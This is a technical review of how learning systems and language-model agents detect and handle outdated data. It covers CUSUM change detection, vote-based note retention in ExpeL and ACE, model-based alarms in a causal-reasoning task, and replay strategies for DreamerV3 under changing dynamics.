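A probe can also disrupt work that was going well. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, using the model Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent acts through text commands. They ran each task twice from the same point, once with an extra command to look around and once without. In some runs, they first replaced one observation with the one from two actions earlier.

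Across 106 tasks, looking again immediately after an outdated observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Looking again after a correct observation turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. It lowered the success rate by 6.5 percentage points among the 93 tasks that the agent would normally complete.

Most of the benefit did not come from the new information either. An extra look four actions after the outdated observation rescued ten tasks, and eight of these also succeeded when the software carried out the look but hid the result from the agent. By then the agent had seen the results of its actions since the outdated observation, so the extra look may have added little.

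Since looking can do harm, Xiao and colleagues trained a small model to decide when it is worthwhile. It estimates the chance of success without looking, p₀, and with looking, p₁, and computes

(1 − p₀)p₁ − 2p₀(1 − p₁),

which counts possible harm twice. If looking would raise the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8, the result is 0.24 − 0.28, and the agent does not look. The model must also judge both an outdated observation and a failure sufficiently likely. On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, this raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 harms. The agent never looked again after a correct observation. A simpler rule, which looked about as often but considered only whether something seemed wrong, gained 2.0 points, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

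In ALFWorld a bad probe can at most cause a task to fail, but outside a simulation some probes are dangerous or irreversible. An agent cannot safely test whether a payment system still works by paying a bill twice, and a robot that tests a weak leg under load may fall. Such probes need a simulator, a harmless version of the action, or a fallback like the one Nguyen and Huynh's robot uses when its lower bound is too low. GLOVE's second procedure, which hides a doubtful record and waits for evidence, avoids the risk, but the agent can't use the record in the meantime.

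Other stored items cannot be checked in time, or at all. A forecaster learns whether last year's pattern still holds only when this year's outcome arrives. An assistant can ask a user whether a preference has changed, but asking about every stored preference would be impractical, and the user may not know the answer. A system can limit its checks to the items its next decision depends on, but to choose among those it still needs some sign of which ones may be outdated.

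## Can a system tell from its own errors that its data is outdated?

A rise in the system's own errors is the sign of outdated data that takes the least extra work to detect, because the system has to predict and act anyway. ADWIN, TEPA and GLOVE all rely on this sign. Yang's simulated walker also relied on it when it had to detect the change by itself, and it recovered about as well as when Yang triggered the response at the right moment. If that result holds generally, a system that monitors its prediction error needs no other way to detect the change.

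A system may not be able to tell from its own errors that its data is outdated. Errors arrive only after the system has acted on the outdated data, a small rise is hard to tell from ordinary noise, and errors can fall while the system's beliefs are still wrong. They also give no information about actions the system no longer tries. How much these problems matter depends on how the system adds up its errors, and the standard method for that comes from industrial quality control.

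### Page's cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page published the method, now called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), in 1954. It keeps a single number S, which starts at zero. Take action A from the earlier example, whose failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.7. After every try, the test does the following:

1. It scores the outcome by the logarithm of how much more probable that outcome is in the new regime than in the old one. A failure is seven times as probable, so it scores ln 7, or about +1.95. A success is a third as probable, so it scores about −1.10.
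2. It adds the score to S.
3. If S is now negative, it resets S to zero.
4. If S has reached a threshold h, it raises the alarm.

The rule is S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + score_n), with an alarm when S_n ≥ h. Here is a short run with h = 5, in which A's failure rate changes after the fifth try.

| Try | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | success | success | failure | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | failure |
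| S | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.95 | 3.89 | 2.79 | 4.74 | 6.69 |

Two successes cancel the isolated failure on try 3. After the change, failures come faster than successes can cancel them, and the alarm sounds on the fifth try in the new regime.

The delay is short mainly because the test resets to zero. A's long record of success therefore doesn't offset later failures, and the delay does not depend on the length of the record. Without the reset, the test would be the earlier likelihood comparison over the whole record, which needed about 770 new tries to start favouring the new rate.

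### False alarms and delay

With h = 5, the test detects this change after just over five tries on average. While A is working normally, the test gives a false alarm roughly once in 750 tries. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

In 1971 Lorden worked out the best possible terms of this trade. Let T be the average number of tries before a false alarm, and D the average delay in detecting a real change, taken at the least favourable moment for the change to occur. As T grows, no test can have a delay much shorter than

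D ≈ ln T / K, where K = q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

Here q₀ and q₁ are the failure rates before and after the change. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the regimes, which equals the average score per try after the change. CUSUM reaches this limit if its scores match the actual change.

For action A, K is about 1.03, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.2 tries to the delay. If A's success rate had slipped from 0.9 to 0.85 instead, K would be about 0.012, and the same reduction in false alarms would add 188 tries. Noise therefore makes a small change slower to detect but doesn't prevent detection. Losses during the delay can still be large. Halving a small drop in accuracy roughly quarters K, so detection takes four times as long. The average loss per try is halved, so the total loss before the alarm doubles.

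### A baseline that moves with the learner

CUSUM compares errors with a known normal level, but a learner that is still improving has no fixed normal level. Yang's agent monitors how badly its world model predicts the next state, and that error drifts during learning even when the world stays the same. A fixed baseline would turn this drift into false alarms. Yang therefore measures each new error against the mean m and standard deviation s of the previous 100 readings, leaving out the latest few:

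z = (error − m) / s, S = max(0, S + z − 0.5), alarm when S > 8.

Subtracting 0.5 from each score keeps S near zero while the errors vary as usual. If the error jumps by three standard deviations, S grows by about 2.5 per reading and passes 8 on the fourth reading. The test takes a reading every 100 frames, so S would take about 400 frames to pass 8. Yang also tried to trigger the alarm from the agent's surprise at single new transitions, but found that signal too weak and noisy.

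The moving baseline makes the test insensitive to slow change. The readings in the baseline are about 55 readings old on average, so an error that climbs by less than about 0.009 standard deviations per reading never rises more than half a standard deviation above the baseline, and S does not build up. The error can still grow by nearly one standard deviation every 10,000 frames for as long as the decline continues. Yang tested only abrupt changes, in an agent that had already settled, and leaves gradual drift to future work.

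### Vote counters as change detectors

Some language-model agents use votes to evaluate their stored notes. ExpeL starts each lesson with a score of 2, adds a point for each vote in its favour, subtracts one for each vote against it, and deletes the lesson when the score reaches zero. ACE counts how often each note has helped and harmed, and its published code flags a note once the harmful count reaches the helpful count. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that such counters are change detectors, and that nobody chose the change they are tuned to detect.

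Suppose a counter rises by one with each success and falls by one with each failure, but cannot exceed a ceiling. Its distance below the ceiling never goes below zero, and follows Page's recursion with scores of +1 for a failure and −1 for a success. In CUSUM, the two scores are equal and opposite only if the failure rate jumps from q to 1 − q, so that a stale note is wrong as often as a fresh one was right. For a note that normally fails 5% of the time, equal scores are therefore the right test for a jump to 95%.

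Many changes do less damage than that. A note may answer many related questions, and a changed fact may make only about a fifth of the answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues' main example is a note whose failure rate rises fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25. Three quarters of its votes are still favourable, so the counter moves away from the alarm by an average of half a point per use.

The next table gives the exact average delay of a counter with a ceiling for three failure rates after the change. Raising the alarm threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms about 19 times rarer, from one in 153,000 uses to one in 2.9 million.

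| Failure rate after the change | Average movement towards the alarm, per use | Delay in uses, alarm at 4 | Delay in uses, alarm at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +0.5 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 232 | 716 |

Each row is a case of a general theorem that Zhou and colleagues prove for counters of this kind:

- If the average movement is towards the alarm, the counter climbs steadily and the delay grows with ln T, as in Lorden's formula. It is longer than the optimum unless the scores fit the change.
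- If the average movement is zero, the counter wanders until it happens to reach the threshold, and the delay grows with (ln T)².
- If the average movement is away from the alarm, only a chance run of failures can set it off. The delay then grows as a power of T. In the example the power is ln 3 / ln 19, or 0.373, so each time false alarms become 19 times rarer, the delay triples.

Wu and Yang stated in 2016 that the delay in the last case is infinite. Zhou and colleagues argue that Wu and Yang overlooked the counter's repeated resets to zero, each of which gives it a new chance of an unlucky run. Their simulations gave an average delay of 231.9 uses, and the theory predicts 232.

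The remedy is to weight each vote by the strength of its evidence. When the failure rate goes from 0.05 to 0.25, a failure should score ln(0.25/0.05), about 1.61, and a success ln(0.75/0.95), about −0.24, so one failure offsets about seven successes. With scores of +7 and −1, a stale note's total moves one point per use towards the alarm on average, while a healthy note's moves 0.6 points away from it. At about the same false-alarm rates as in the table, this rule detects the change in 41 and 54 uses instead of 232 and 716. If the designer knows only a range for the new failure rate, it is safest to set the weights for the smallest change in that range.

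### Banked credit

The counters in ExpeL and ACE have no upper limit, so they lack the reset that lets CUSUM detect changes quickly. A note that fails 5% of the time gains 0.9 points per use on average, or about 900 points in 1,000 uses. If its failure rate then rises to 75%, it loses half a point per use and stays in service for about 1,800 more uses.

If the rate rises only to 0.25, a stale note keeps gaining points and may never leave the store. Even if it has no points from before the change, the probability that it stays forever is at least 0.50 under ACE's rule and 0.89 under ExpeL's. A note with 900 points from before the change is practically certain to stay, because its old successes outweigh the new failures, as they do in an average over the whole store.

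### Measured stale answers

Zhou and colleagues tested these rules on questions that require following two to four links in a database, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. The stored item is a lookup table of answers the agent worked out earlier, so it doesn't have to repeat the steps. They then edited the database, drew 200,000 questions per run, and checked a random tenth of the stored answers. They adapted the retention rules of ExpeL and ACE to this setting, with one vote for each checked answer. The table shows the number of stale answers per 10,000 questions when nobody told the system about the edits.

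| Model | ExpeL-style votes | ACE-style votes | Zhou and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 |
| Granite-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 |

Part of this gap arises because Zhou and colleagues' method also tests each stored table against step-by-step reasoning before trusting it, and so uses stored answers less often. To compare change detection alone, they applied all the rules to the same 156 tables that had gone stale, with the same checked answers. At the end of the run, 50% of these tables were still in use under ExpeL's rule and 47% under ACE's, compared with 2% under CUSUM with fitted weights. The average delay was about 4,000 uses for the vote counters and 67 for CUSUM.

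For example, an edit cut one table's reliability from 100% to 37%, and CUSUM raised an alarm on the fourth checked answer. At that failure rate, a vote counter loses only about a quarter of a point per checked answer, and it first had to cancel the points from a long series of successes, so neither counter had retired the table by the end of the run. The table gave 2,427 stale answers under the counters and 29 under CUSUM.

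These results support the point about banked credit more than the point about the sevenfold weight. The edits usually spoiled most of a table and left average failure rates of 0.75 to 0.90, so a counter with equal votes still moved towards the alarm. With a ceiling, that counter needed only 3.7 to 6.1 times as many uses as CUSUM. On four of the five models, the best single weight for a failure was lower than the weight for a success. Among 217 tables that were only partly stale, the best weight was between 5 and 7, close to the predicted 4.8, but equal votes needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses.

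The gap was larger on code, where counters served 35 to 73 times as many stale answers as Zhou and colleagues' method. The stored items were programs that had passed their tests, and they went stale when the requirements or the behaviour of a Python function changed. Most of these programs had never failed before they went stale. For such a program, a single failure is nearly conclusive evidence that it is stale, and any rule that weighs each failure against a fixed number of successes gives that failure too little weight.

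A system can serve more stale answers and still be more accurate. In a test on real changes to Wikidata between 1992 and 2016, a typical change affected 3.3% of a table's answers per year. The counters left 84% of the stale tables in service, compared with 37% for CUSUM. They served three times as many stale answers as a version of the full method without edit notices that withdraw tables, but were 3.5 points more accurate than that version, because using a slightly outdated table was still more accurate than reasoning from scratch.

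All of this depends on a verifier, such as a database query or a set of tests, that determines whether each checked answer was right. The theorem also assumes that outcomes are independent, with one failure rate before the change and another after it. If hard questions arrive in clusters, failures do too, and false alarms become more common than the theory predicts. Verifying only one use in ten also stretches a detection delay of 41 checked answers to about 410 uses. In the original ExpeL and ACE, a language model casts the votes, and its mistakes would add noise that these experiments leave out.

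### A language model as the alarm

An agent can also check for contradictions by asking another model whether its current theory still fits the evidence. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a task from research on children's learning. The agent places objects on a machine that lights up according to a hidden rule. It has to say which objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them or any one. At first the machine needs objects A and B together. After it has lit up a set number of times, the rule changes without notice.

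The experiment compared three agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first had only the task description. The second also followed a fixed four-stage plan: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and verify. The third had the same plan and a set of monitors. After the tenth step, one monitor used a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, to score from 0 to 10 how strongly recent events suggested that a rule had stopped working. If the score was 6 or higher, the software notified the agent that the rule seemed to have changed and added a stage for finding the new one.

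After a rule change, the agent with monitors gave correct answers only after this alarm. This held across five sets of runs with 136 alarms, and in each set at least 90.5% of the alarms led to a correct answer. The agents without monitors adapted too, so Alderete and colleagues' claim that the alarm is a necessary condition for adapting can be true only of the agent that had it. When the second rule was easy, the plain agent was right in 79 of the 81 episodes in which it kept experimenting long enough to light the machine again. The next table gives the results of 50 episodes per agent with a harder second rule, under which the machine needs C, D and E together.

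| Agent | Answered before the change | Stopped at the change, wrong | Continued, right | Continued, wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 13 | 7 | 22 | 8 | 35 |
| Fixed plan | 3 | 14 | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| Fixed plan and monitors | 4 | 3 | 41 | 2 | 45 |

The monitors reduced the number of agents that stopped too soon from 14 to 3 (p = 0.003) but made almost no difference to agents that continued. A contradiction strong enough to set off the monitor is probably also strong enough for the main model to detect, which would explain why the alarm preceded every success but did not cause all of them.

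It is less clear how the monitor kept agents from stopping. According to Alderete and colleagues, the agents that stopped at the change had seen no evidence of the new rule. If so, they had made no error that a monitor could detect. But the researchers sorted the episodes by how often the machine had lit up, so an agent that saw A and B fail and still answered "A and B" would be in the same group. If many agents in that group had seen such a failure, the monitor may have helped by making them take it into account.

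An alarm is also of little use to an agent that can't act on it. In another version of the task, the right objects lit the machine only 70% of the time. A monitor for chance effects raised an alarm in 77% of the episodes, but the agent that had the monitors was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% for each of the other agents. That agent had no procedure for collecting enough repeated trials to tell bad luck from a wrong hypothesis.

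### Falling error with wrong beliefs

An error signal measures the gap between what a system expects and what it observes. The system can close that gap by correcting its beliefs or by adapting to misleading evidence. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) demonstrates the second case. The title refers to the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. After every measurement, the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference between the measured and predicted values.

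Or's agent gathers evidence for a question over 30 steps. It represents its current understanding as a list of numbers, x, which starts as a representation of the question. At each step it retrieves a passage, represented by y, and the error is

1 − cos(x, y),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. From step 5 onwards, the search tool receives a query that belongs to a different question. The passages it returns are real text on the wrong subject.

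The baseline agent keeps moving x towards whatever it retrieves. At Or's correction rate of 0.35, a simple weighted average would close 88% of the gap to a constant wrong signal within five steps. The error falls, so a monitor of recent errors indicates that the system is returning to normal. But the agent has moved away from its question. Or measures this drift separately as 1 − cos(x, x₀), where x₀ is the starting point. Averaged over 120 episodes, the baseline ended up much further from its question than an agent with a monitor and a recovery procedure, although its errors had declined.

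The alarm went off in 7% of the baseline's episodes and 79% of the other agent's, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began. These rates are hard to interpret. In Or's published algorithm, the two agents update in the same way until the first alarm, so the difference in their alarm rates is unexplained. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the monitor's score in normal operation. If Or computed this percentile over single steps, one normal step in twenty would exceed it, and episodes without a fault would often set off the alarm too. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for whole episodes.

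Only 3% of the detected cases, about three episodes, returned to normal, and none did when Or removed the option of switching to another source of evidence. Or concludes that an agent cannot recover by adjusting its internal state alone. The argument is sound, since no adjustment of x can make the search tool return the right passages, but a difference of about three episodes adds little support. Or also defines recovery as a fall in the error score, although the baseline lowered that same score by drifting. When Or disabled the limit on how strongly new evidence changes x, the recovery rate rose to 19%, but some of those recoveries may have been faster adaptation to the wrong passages.

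The fault in Or's case is a broken tool rather than a regime change, but the same thing can happen to a learner that refits to its own stored data. Its error on that data falls as the fit improves, however outdated the data is.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would run the same system on the same changes with two different alarms, one triggered by the system's own errors and one triggered at the true moment of each change. The difference in total loss would measure the extra loss from relying on errors. Yang made this comparison for a single change, a doubling of gravity, and found almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test by varying the share of database edits they announced. When the system withdrew a stored table only after an announcement, it gave 125 stale answers per 10,000 questions with 80% of the edits announced and 810 with none. Adding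 CUSUM, an alarm based on the system's accumulated errors, reduced these figures to 13 and 66, and announcing every edit reduced stale answers to zero. For large changes with verified outcomes, monitoring errors therefore seems to give most of the benefit of an outside notice.

The open cases are small changes, gradual changes and changes that do not raise the error. A fair comparison would include all three and set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, because a detector can always appear faster by raising more false alarms. It would also test the system's beliefs on fresh cases from the new regime that the system neither chooses nor learns from. A system like Or's baseline would then show a low error on its own evidence and a high error on the fresh cases.

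When a language model serves as an agent's alarm, the experiment should control when the alarm sounds. The software could withhold the alarm message in half of the episodes in which it would have been sent, and send the same message at random times in other episodes. If agents do as well without the message, they could already learn from their own errors. If a message at a random time helps just as much, the benefit comes from telling the agent to keep looking, and detecting a contradiction adds nothing.

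## When does forgetting help, and when does it hurt?

After an alarm signals a regime change, the system still has to decide whether to delete its old data. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) concludes that whether forgetting helps depends on how much the dynamics (the way a body responds to commands) have changed and whether the old dynamics return. Forgetting helped Yang's simulated walker when gravity doubled, but not when it rose by 50%.

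### How much weight old data deserves

Suppose a system is estimating a single quantity, such as how strongly a joint responds to a command. It has n_o old observations from before the regime change and n_f fresh ones from after it, each with noise variance σ². The change shifted the quantity by M, the *mismatch*. The system averages each group separately, then combines the averages, with weight β on the old one and 1 − β on the fresh one.

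The old average is off by M, so the combined estimate is off by βM. An average of n observations has variance σ²/n, and multiplying it by a weight multiplies the variance by the square of that weight. The expected squared error is therefore

E(β) = β²M² + β²σ²/n_o + (1 − β)²σ²/n_f.

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best weight on the old data:

β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f).

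The table works this out for 1,000 old and 50 fresh observations with σ² = 1. Errors are multiplied by 1,000.

| Mismatch M | Best weight on old data | Error at the best weight | Error with fresh data only | Error with all data weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 7.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 19.6 | 20 | 908 |

At a mismatch of 0.1, a system that deletes its old data has twice the error of one that treats all its data alike. At a mismatch of 1, deletion adds almost no error, and treating all data alike makes the error 45 times as large.

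The formula can also be used to convert old data into an equivalent number of fresh observations. The old average has an expected squared error of M² + σ²/n_o. At a mismatch of 0.1, the average of 1,000 old observations is about as accurate as the average of 91 fresh ones. At a mismatch of 1, it is about as accurate as a single fresh observation. However long the record, its average can't be more accurate than the average of σ²/M² fresh observations. When action A's success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3, its whole record became less useful than one new try for estimating the new rate.

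Economists had already derived the same weight in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013). After a single abrupt change, all observations from the same regime should count equally, and a fresh one should count 1 + n_oM²/σ² times as much as an old one. That is 11 times at a mismatch of 0.1 and 1,001 times at a mismatch of 1. Exponential discounting fits this pattern badly because its weights decline smoothly with age. In one case they calculated, 95 observations come before a shift of one standard deviation and five come after it. Compared with weighting all 100 observations equally, the best weights reduce the squared forecast error by 39%, using only the five fresh observations reduces it by 37%, and exponential smoothing with a factor of 0.95 reduces it by less than 8%.

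In practice, a system knows neither M nor the date of the change. Pesaran and colleagues find that getting the date right generally matters more than knowing the size of the change. When they forecast economic output in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, methods that relied on an estimated date did poorly. The largest improvement over weighting all observations equally came from averaging the weights that would be best for each possible date.

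### When a window beats the full store

Replay agents usually keep or delete a transition rather than weight it. Let N be the number of items in the full store and w the number in a window of recent ones, and let ρ and ρ_w be the stale shares of each. According to Yang and colleagues, switching from the store to the window lowers the squared error by

(ρ² − ρ_w²)M² − σ²(1/w − 1/N),

which is the bias that the window removes minus the noise that it adds. If the window has the smaller stale share, it wins once the mismatch exceeds

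M* = σ √[(1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²)].

With 1,000 old and 50 fresh observations, a window of 50 beats the full store when the mismatch is above about 0.145. When the window holds exactly the fresh data, as it does here, this threshold M* equals σ√(1/n_o + 1/n_f), which is also the standard error of the difference between the old and fresh averages. A system therefore cannot reliably determine whether a mismatch near the threshold is above or below it, though a wrong choice there adds little error.

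Keeping some data from before a change often helps. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that it can be optimal. With 50 fresh observations and a mismatch of 0.2, the best window holds about 67 observations, 17 of them stale.

A system can apply this kind of rule even when M is unknown. In an example from *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), the mean shifts halfway through 500 observations. The average of the last 250 then differs from the average of all 500 by about half the shift, and the method uses the shorter window only if the square of that difference exceeds a threshold. Neural networks face the same trade-off. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) derives bounds in which the error from having only s observations shrinks roughly as 1/s for linear models but more slowly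 for networks, which suggests that a network needs a longer window to reach the same accuracy.

All of this assumes that the window is fresher than the store. When an earlier regime has just returned, the window may hold only data from the regime that just ended, so ρ_w is 1 while ρ is lower. The window then adds bias as well as noise, and a larger mismatch makes this worse.

### Whether age identifies stale data

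Yang and colleagues measure this with a number they call *age-staleness AUC*. It is the probability that a randomly chosen stale item is older than a randomly chosen fresh one, with ties counted as half. At 1, deleting the oldest items removes all the stale data before it touches any fresh data. At 0.5, age is no better than chance. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups.)

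After a permanent change, the AUC is always 1 because every stale item is older than every fresh one. This may not hold if an earlier regime returns. Suppose a store holds 100 items from the original regime, then 20 from a changed one, and then 10 from the original regime after it returns. The 20 items in the middle are now stale, and only 10 of the 110 fresh items are newer than they are. The AUC is 10/110, or about 0.09, so deleting the oldest items first would remove good data before stale data. If the original regime instead returns for 20 items and the changed one then comes back for 10, the AUC rises to about 0.89.

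In Yang and colleagues' main recurring test, the AUC averaged 0.54 over time. The example suggests that such an average may combine periods when the changed regime is active and age is a good guide with periods when the original regime has returned and age is a bad one.

### The walker experiment

Yang and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on the simulated walker, saved it, and continued from the same saved agent with different replay strategies. After 40,000 frames they changed the dynamics, then measured the average return over the next 90,000. They did this with five seeds. In one condition the force of all motors fell to half for good, in another a single motor stopped working for good, and in a third the motors alternated between full and half force every 20,000 frames. A control had no change at all. The agent replayed its data in one of four ways:

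- Passive replay drew on the full buffer, which had room for a million transitions.
- Recency drew only on the newest 10,000, starting before the change.
- Error-weighted replay kept everything but adjusted the weight of each transition according to how badly the current model predicted it.
- Diversity replay combined recent data with a broad sample of the past.

The table gives mean returns with standard errors.

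| Change | Age-staleness AUC | Passive | Recency | Error-weighted | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half force, permanent | 1.00 | 177 ± 21 | 323 ± 30 | 163 ± 13 | 387 ± 27 |
| One motor dead, permanent | 1.00 | 232 ± 40 | 404 ± 34 | 246 ± 48 | 418 ± 28 |
| Half force, recurring | 0.54 | 481 ± 17 | 290 ± 19 | 464 ± 11 | 484 ± 24 |
| None | undefined | 936 ± 3 | 735 ± 27 | 936 ± 4 | 816 ± 22 |

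Recency raised the return by 146 points when the loss of force was permanent and lowered it by 191 when the same loss came and went, so the size of a change is not enough to choose a strategy. But recency also lowered the return by 201 points when nothing changed. This means that a window of 10,000 reduces the return by itself, and the returning regime may not explain all of the drop under recurrence.

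Two controls help separate these causes. One agent kept a random sample of 10,000 transitions from its whole history. The other deleted its buffer once, at the first change, and then let it grow again. Yang and colleagues ran both controls from newly trained agents, so the figures for passive replay and recency differ slightly from those above.

| Change | Passive | Recency | Random 10,000 | One deletion |
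|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half force, permanent | 220 ± 21 | 288 ± 22 | 128 ± 14 | 425 ± 66 |
| Half force, recurring | 487 ± 19 | 287 ± 12 | 249 ± 14 | 312 ± 38 |

The random sample did worse than passive replay in both conditions, so the gain from recency does not come from having a smaller buffer. A single deletion did best after the permanent change, which fits the earlier suspicion that a lasting cap hurts an agent's performance. When the old regime returned, the single deletion still scored 175 points below passive replay and did worse in all five seeds. Without a matching run in an unchanged world, one can't tell how much of that loss comes from deleting data from a regime that returned and how much from having less data for a while.

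### Why prediction error did not pick out stale data

In the experiment, weighting stored transitions by prediction error made almost no difference, with returns staying within 17 points of passive replay in every condition. The agent avoided the losses from favoring recent data but also missed the gains. This weighting is meant to be less crude than a cut by age. If the model has learned the new dynamics, it should predict stale transitions badly, and the agent could then train on them less.

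A likely reason is that the model keeps training on its old transitions and so still predicts them well. Just after a change, it predicts the new transitions badly. The signal would become useful only once the model had forgotten the old regime, and by then the agent would no longer need it. This is a conjecture, because Yang and colleagues did not measure the errors on old and new transitions separately.

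### Diversity replay

The diversity strategy comes from WMAR (World Models with Augmented Replay), which Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024) built on DreamerV3 in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*. It splits the memory into two equal buffers of about 262,000 observations each. One holds the most recent data, and the other holds a uniform random sample of everything the agent has seen. Each training batch comes from one of the two, chosen with equal probability, so recent experience always makes up at least half of the training data and older experience never disappears altogether. After four tasks of equal length, the first still makes up about an eighth of the training data.

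The original aim was to stop an agent from forgetting old tasks while it learned new ones. On four Atari games played one after another, average forgetting was 0.07 with WMAR and 0.67 with an ordinary buffer of the same total size, where 1 is the gap between random play and an agent trained on that game alone. The ordinary buffer was better for learning new games. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six games and found the same tradeoff of slower learning for better retention. The benefit was clearest when the agent went through the games a second time. Giving the long-term sample a larger share of memory tended to reduce forgetting and slow new learning, but the differences were about as large as those between seeds.

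In those tests the old data never became outdated, because a recording of one Atari game still describes that game accurately and the screen shows which game is being played. The walker is a harder case because the same posture and command lead to different movements in the two regimes. Diversity replay still had the highest mean return under all three changes. It was clearly better than passive replay after both permanent changes and about equal to it under the recurring change.

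The error formula doesn't predict this result. It implies that an agent that keeps drawing stale data from its long-term sample should have a biased estimate and do worse than recency after a large change. But the formula describes a system that estimates one number, while DreamerV3's world model carries a memory of its recent steps. The model may be able to use that memory to infer which regime it is in and predict accordingly, if it trains on enough data from each regime. Nobody has tested this explanation on the walker.

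Diversity replay lost 120 points when nothing changed. The retention study does not give the sizes of the two buffers in its version, so it is unclear whether the agent stored too little or trained too often on recent data.

### How large, how often, and in which agent

Yang and colleagues then varied the size of the permanent loss of motor force. Recency did worse than passive replay when the motors kept 70% of their force or more, and better when they kept half. With newly trained agents, recency's return minus passive replay's was −154 ± 36 at 60% and +68 ± 26 at 50%, so the better strategy changed within a narrow range. At 30%, every strategy was close to the lowest possible return, so the comparison is not very informative.

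The same study also varied how often the original dynamics returned. As the average AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.53, recency went from 146 points ahead to 287 behind. At an AUC of 0.87 it was 19 points behind, a gap too small to show which did better. More frequent returns also give the agent less time in each regime, so the AUC alone may not explain the trend. Doubling the window to 20,000 transitions reduced the loss under recurrence at every frequency tested.

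The next table shows how far the results carry over to other settings: the running Cheetah figure, a different model-based learner (TD-MPC2), and two disturbances from an outside benchmark, Real-World RL. All values are differences from passive replay.

| Setting | Change | Recency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Motor damage, permanent | +184 ± 35 | +111 ± 39 |
| Cheetah | Recurring | −126 ± 12 | −42 ± 22 |
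| TD-MPC2 | Motor damage, permanent | +8 ± 15 | not tested |
| TD-MPC2 | Recurring | −123 ± 13 | not tested |
| Real-World RL | Joint damping, cyclic | −222 ± 32 | not tested |
| Real-World RL | Friction, falling steadily | +94 ± 58 | not tested |

Recency did worse in every condition where regimes recurred, but it did not reliably help in every condition where the change was permanent. TD-MPC2 kept a return near 800 after the damage with its full buffer, so there was little for forgetting to improve. The evidence that forgetting hurts when regimes recur is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps after a permanent change. Diversity replay also looks less impressive on Cheetah, where recency beat it after damage and passive replay beat it when regimes recurred.

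### An automatic selector

In a simulator, the researchers know which transitions are stale. A real robot would have to estimate this, so Yang and colleagues built a selector that uses only the robot's commands and the measured speeds of its joints. For each episode and joint it computes

K = Σ (v_{t+1} − v_t) a_t / Σ a_t²,

where a_t is the command at time t and v_t the joint's speed. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) K shows how strongly the joint responds to a command, so it falls when a motor weakens. An algorithm then cuts the series of K values into stretches with different averages, and the selector labels a stretch as stale if it differs clearly from the latest one. From these labels it estimates the AUC and the size of the change, and it chooses recency only if the AUC is at least 0.87 and the estimated loss of response at least 40%.

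The selector detected the permanent halving of motor force in all five seeds, one episode after it happened, but chose the better strategy, recency, in only three. The true AUC was 1 and the true loss 50%, so with correct estimates it would have chosen recency every time. In one failed run it estimated an AUC of 0.72 and a loss of 36%. In the other, its loss estimate of 43% was high enough to choose recency, but its AUC estimate of 0.47 was too low. Labelling the whole history correctly is evidently harder than detecting a change. K also depends on how the robot moves and what it touches, and it can drift while the motors stay the same.

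Across 24 recorded histories, including recurring changes and a milder permanent one, the selector chose the better strategy 19 times. A rule of never forgetting could have matched that score, since it would have been wrong in the five runs with halved force and could have been right in the other 19. The selector's thresholds also come from the same simulated body on which Yang and colleagues tested it, and the selector analyses each history only after the run is complete.

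Another problem with the AUC threshold is that Yang and colleagues derived 0.87 from averages over time, but the selector compares it with the AUC at a single moment. In the example with 100 original items, the AUC was 0.89 in the middle of a recurring pattern, so a selector with perfect labels would have discarded data that would soon be needed.

### Predicting whether a regime will return

Better estimates of the past cannot remove this difficulty. The permanent and recurring conditions both begin with the same halving of motor force, and the AUC is 1 in both until the original dynamics return in the recurring condition, so the data from that one change cannot distinguish them. A forecast of whether the old regime will return would settle whether to forget the old data.

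A rough forecast is enough. On the walker, recency gained 146 points if the loss of force lasted and lost 191 if it alternated. If those were the only possibilities, forgetting would help on average whenever the chance of a return was below about 43%. Knowing the cause of a change may provide such a forecast, since a robot that picks up a load will probably put it down again, but a worn motor does not recover on its own.

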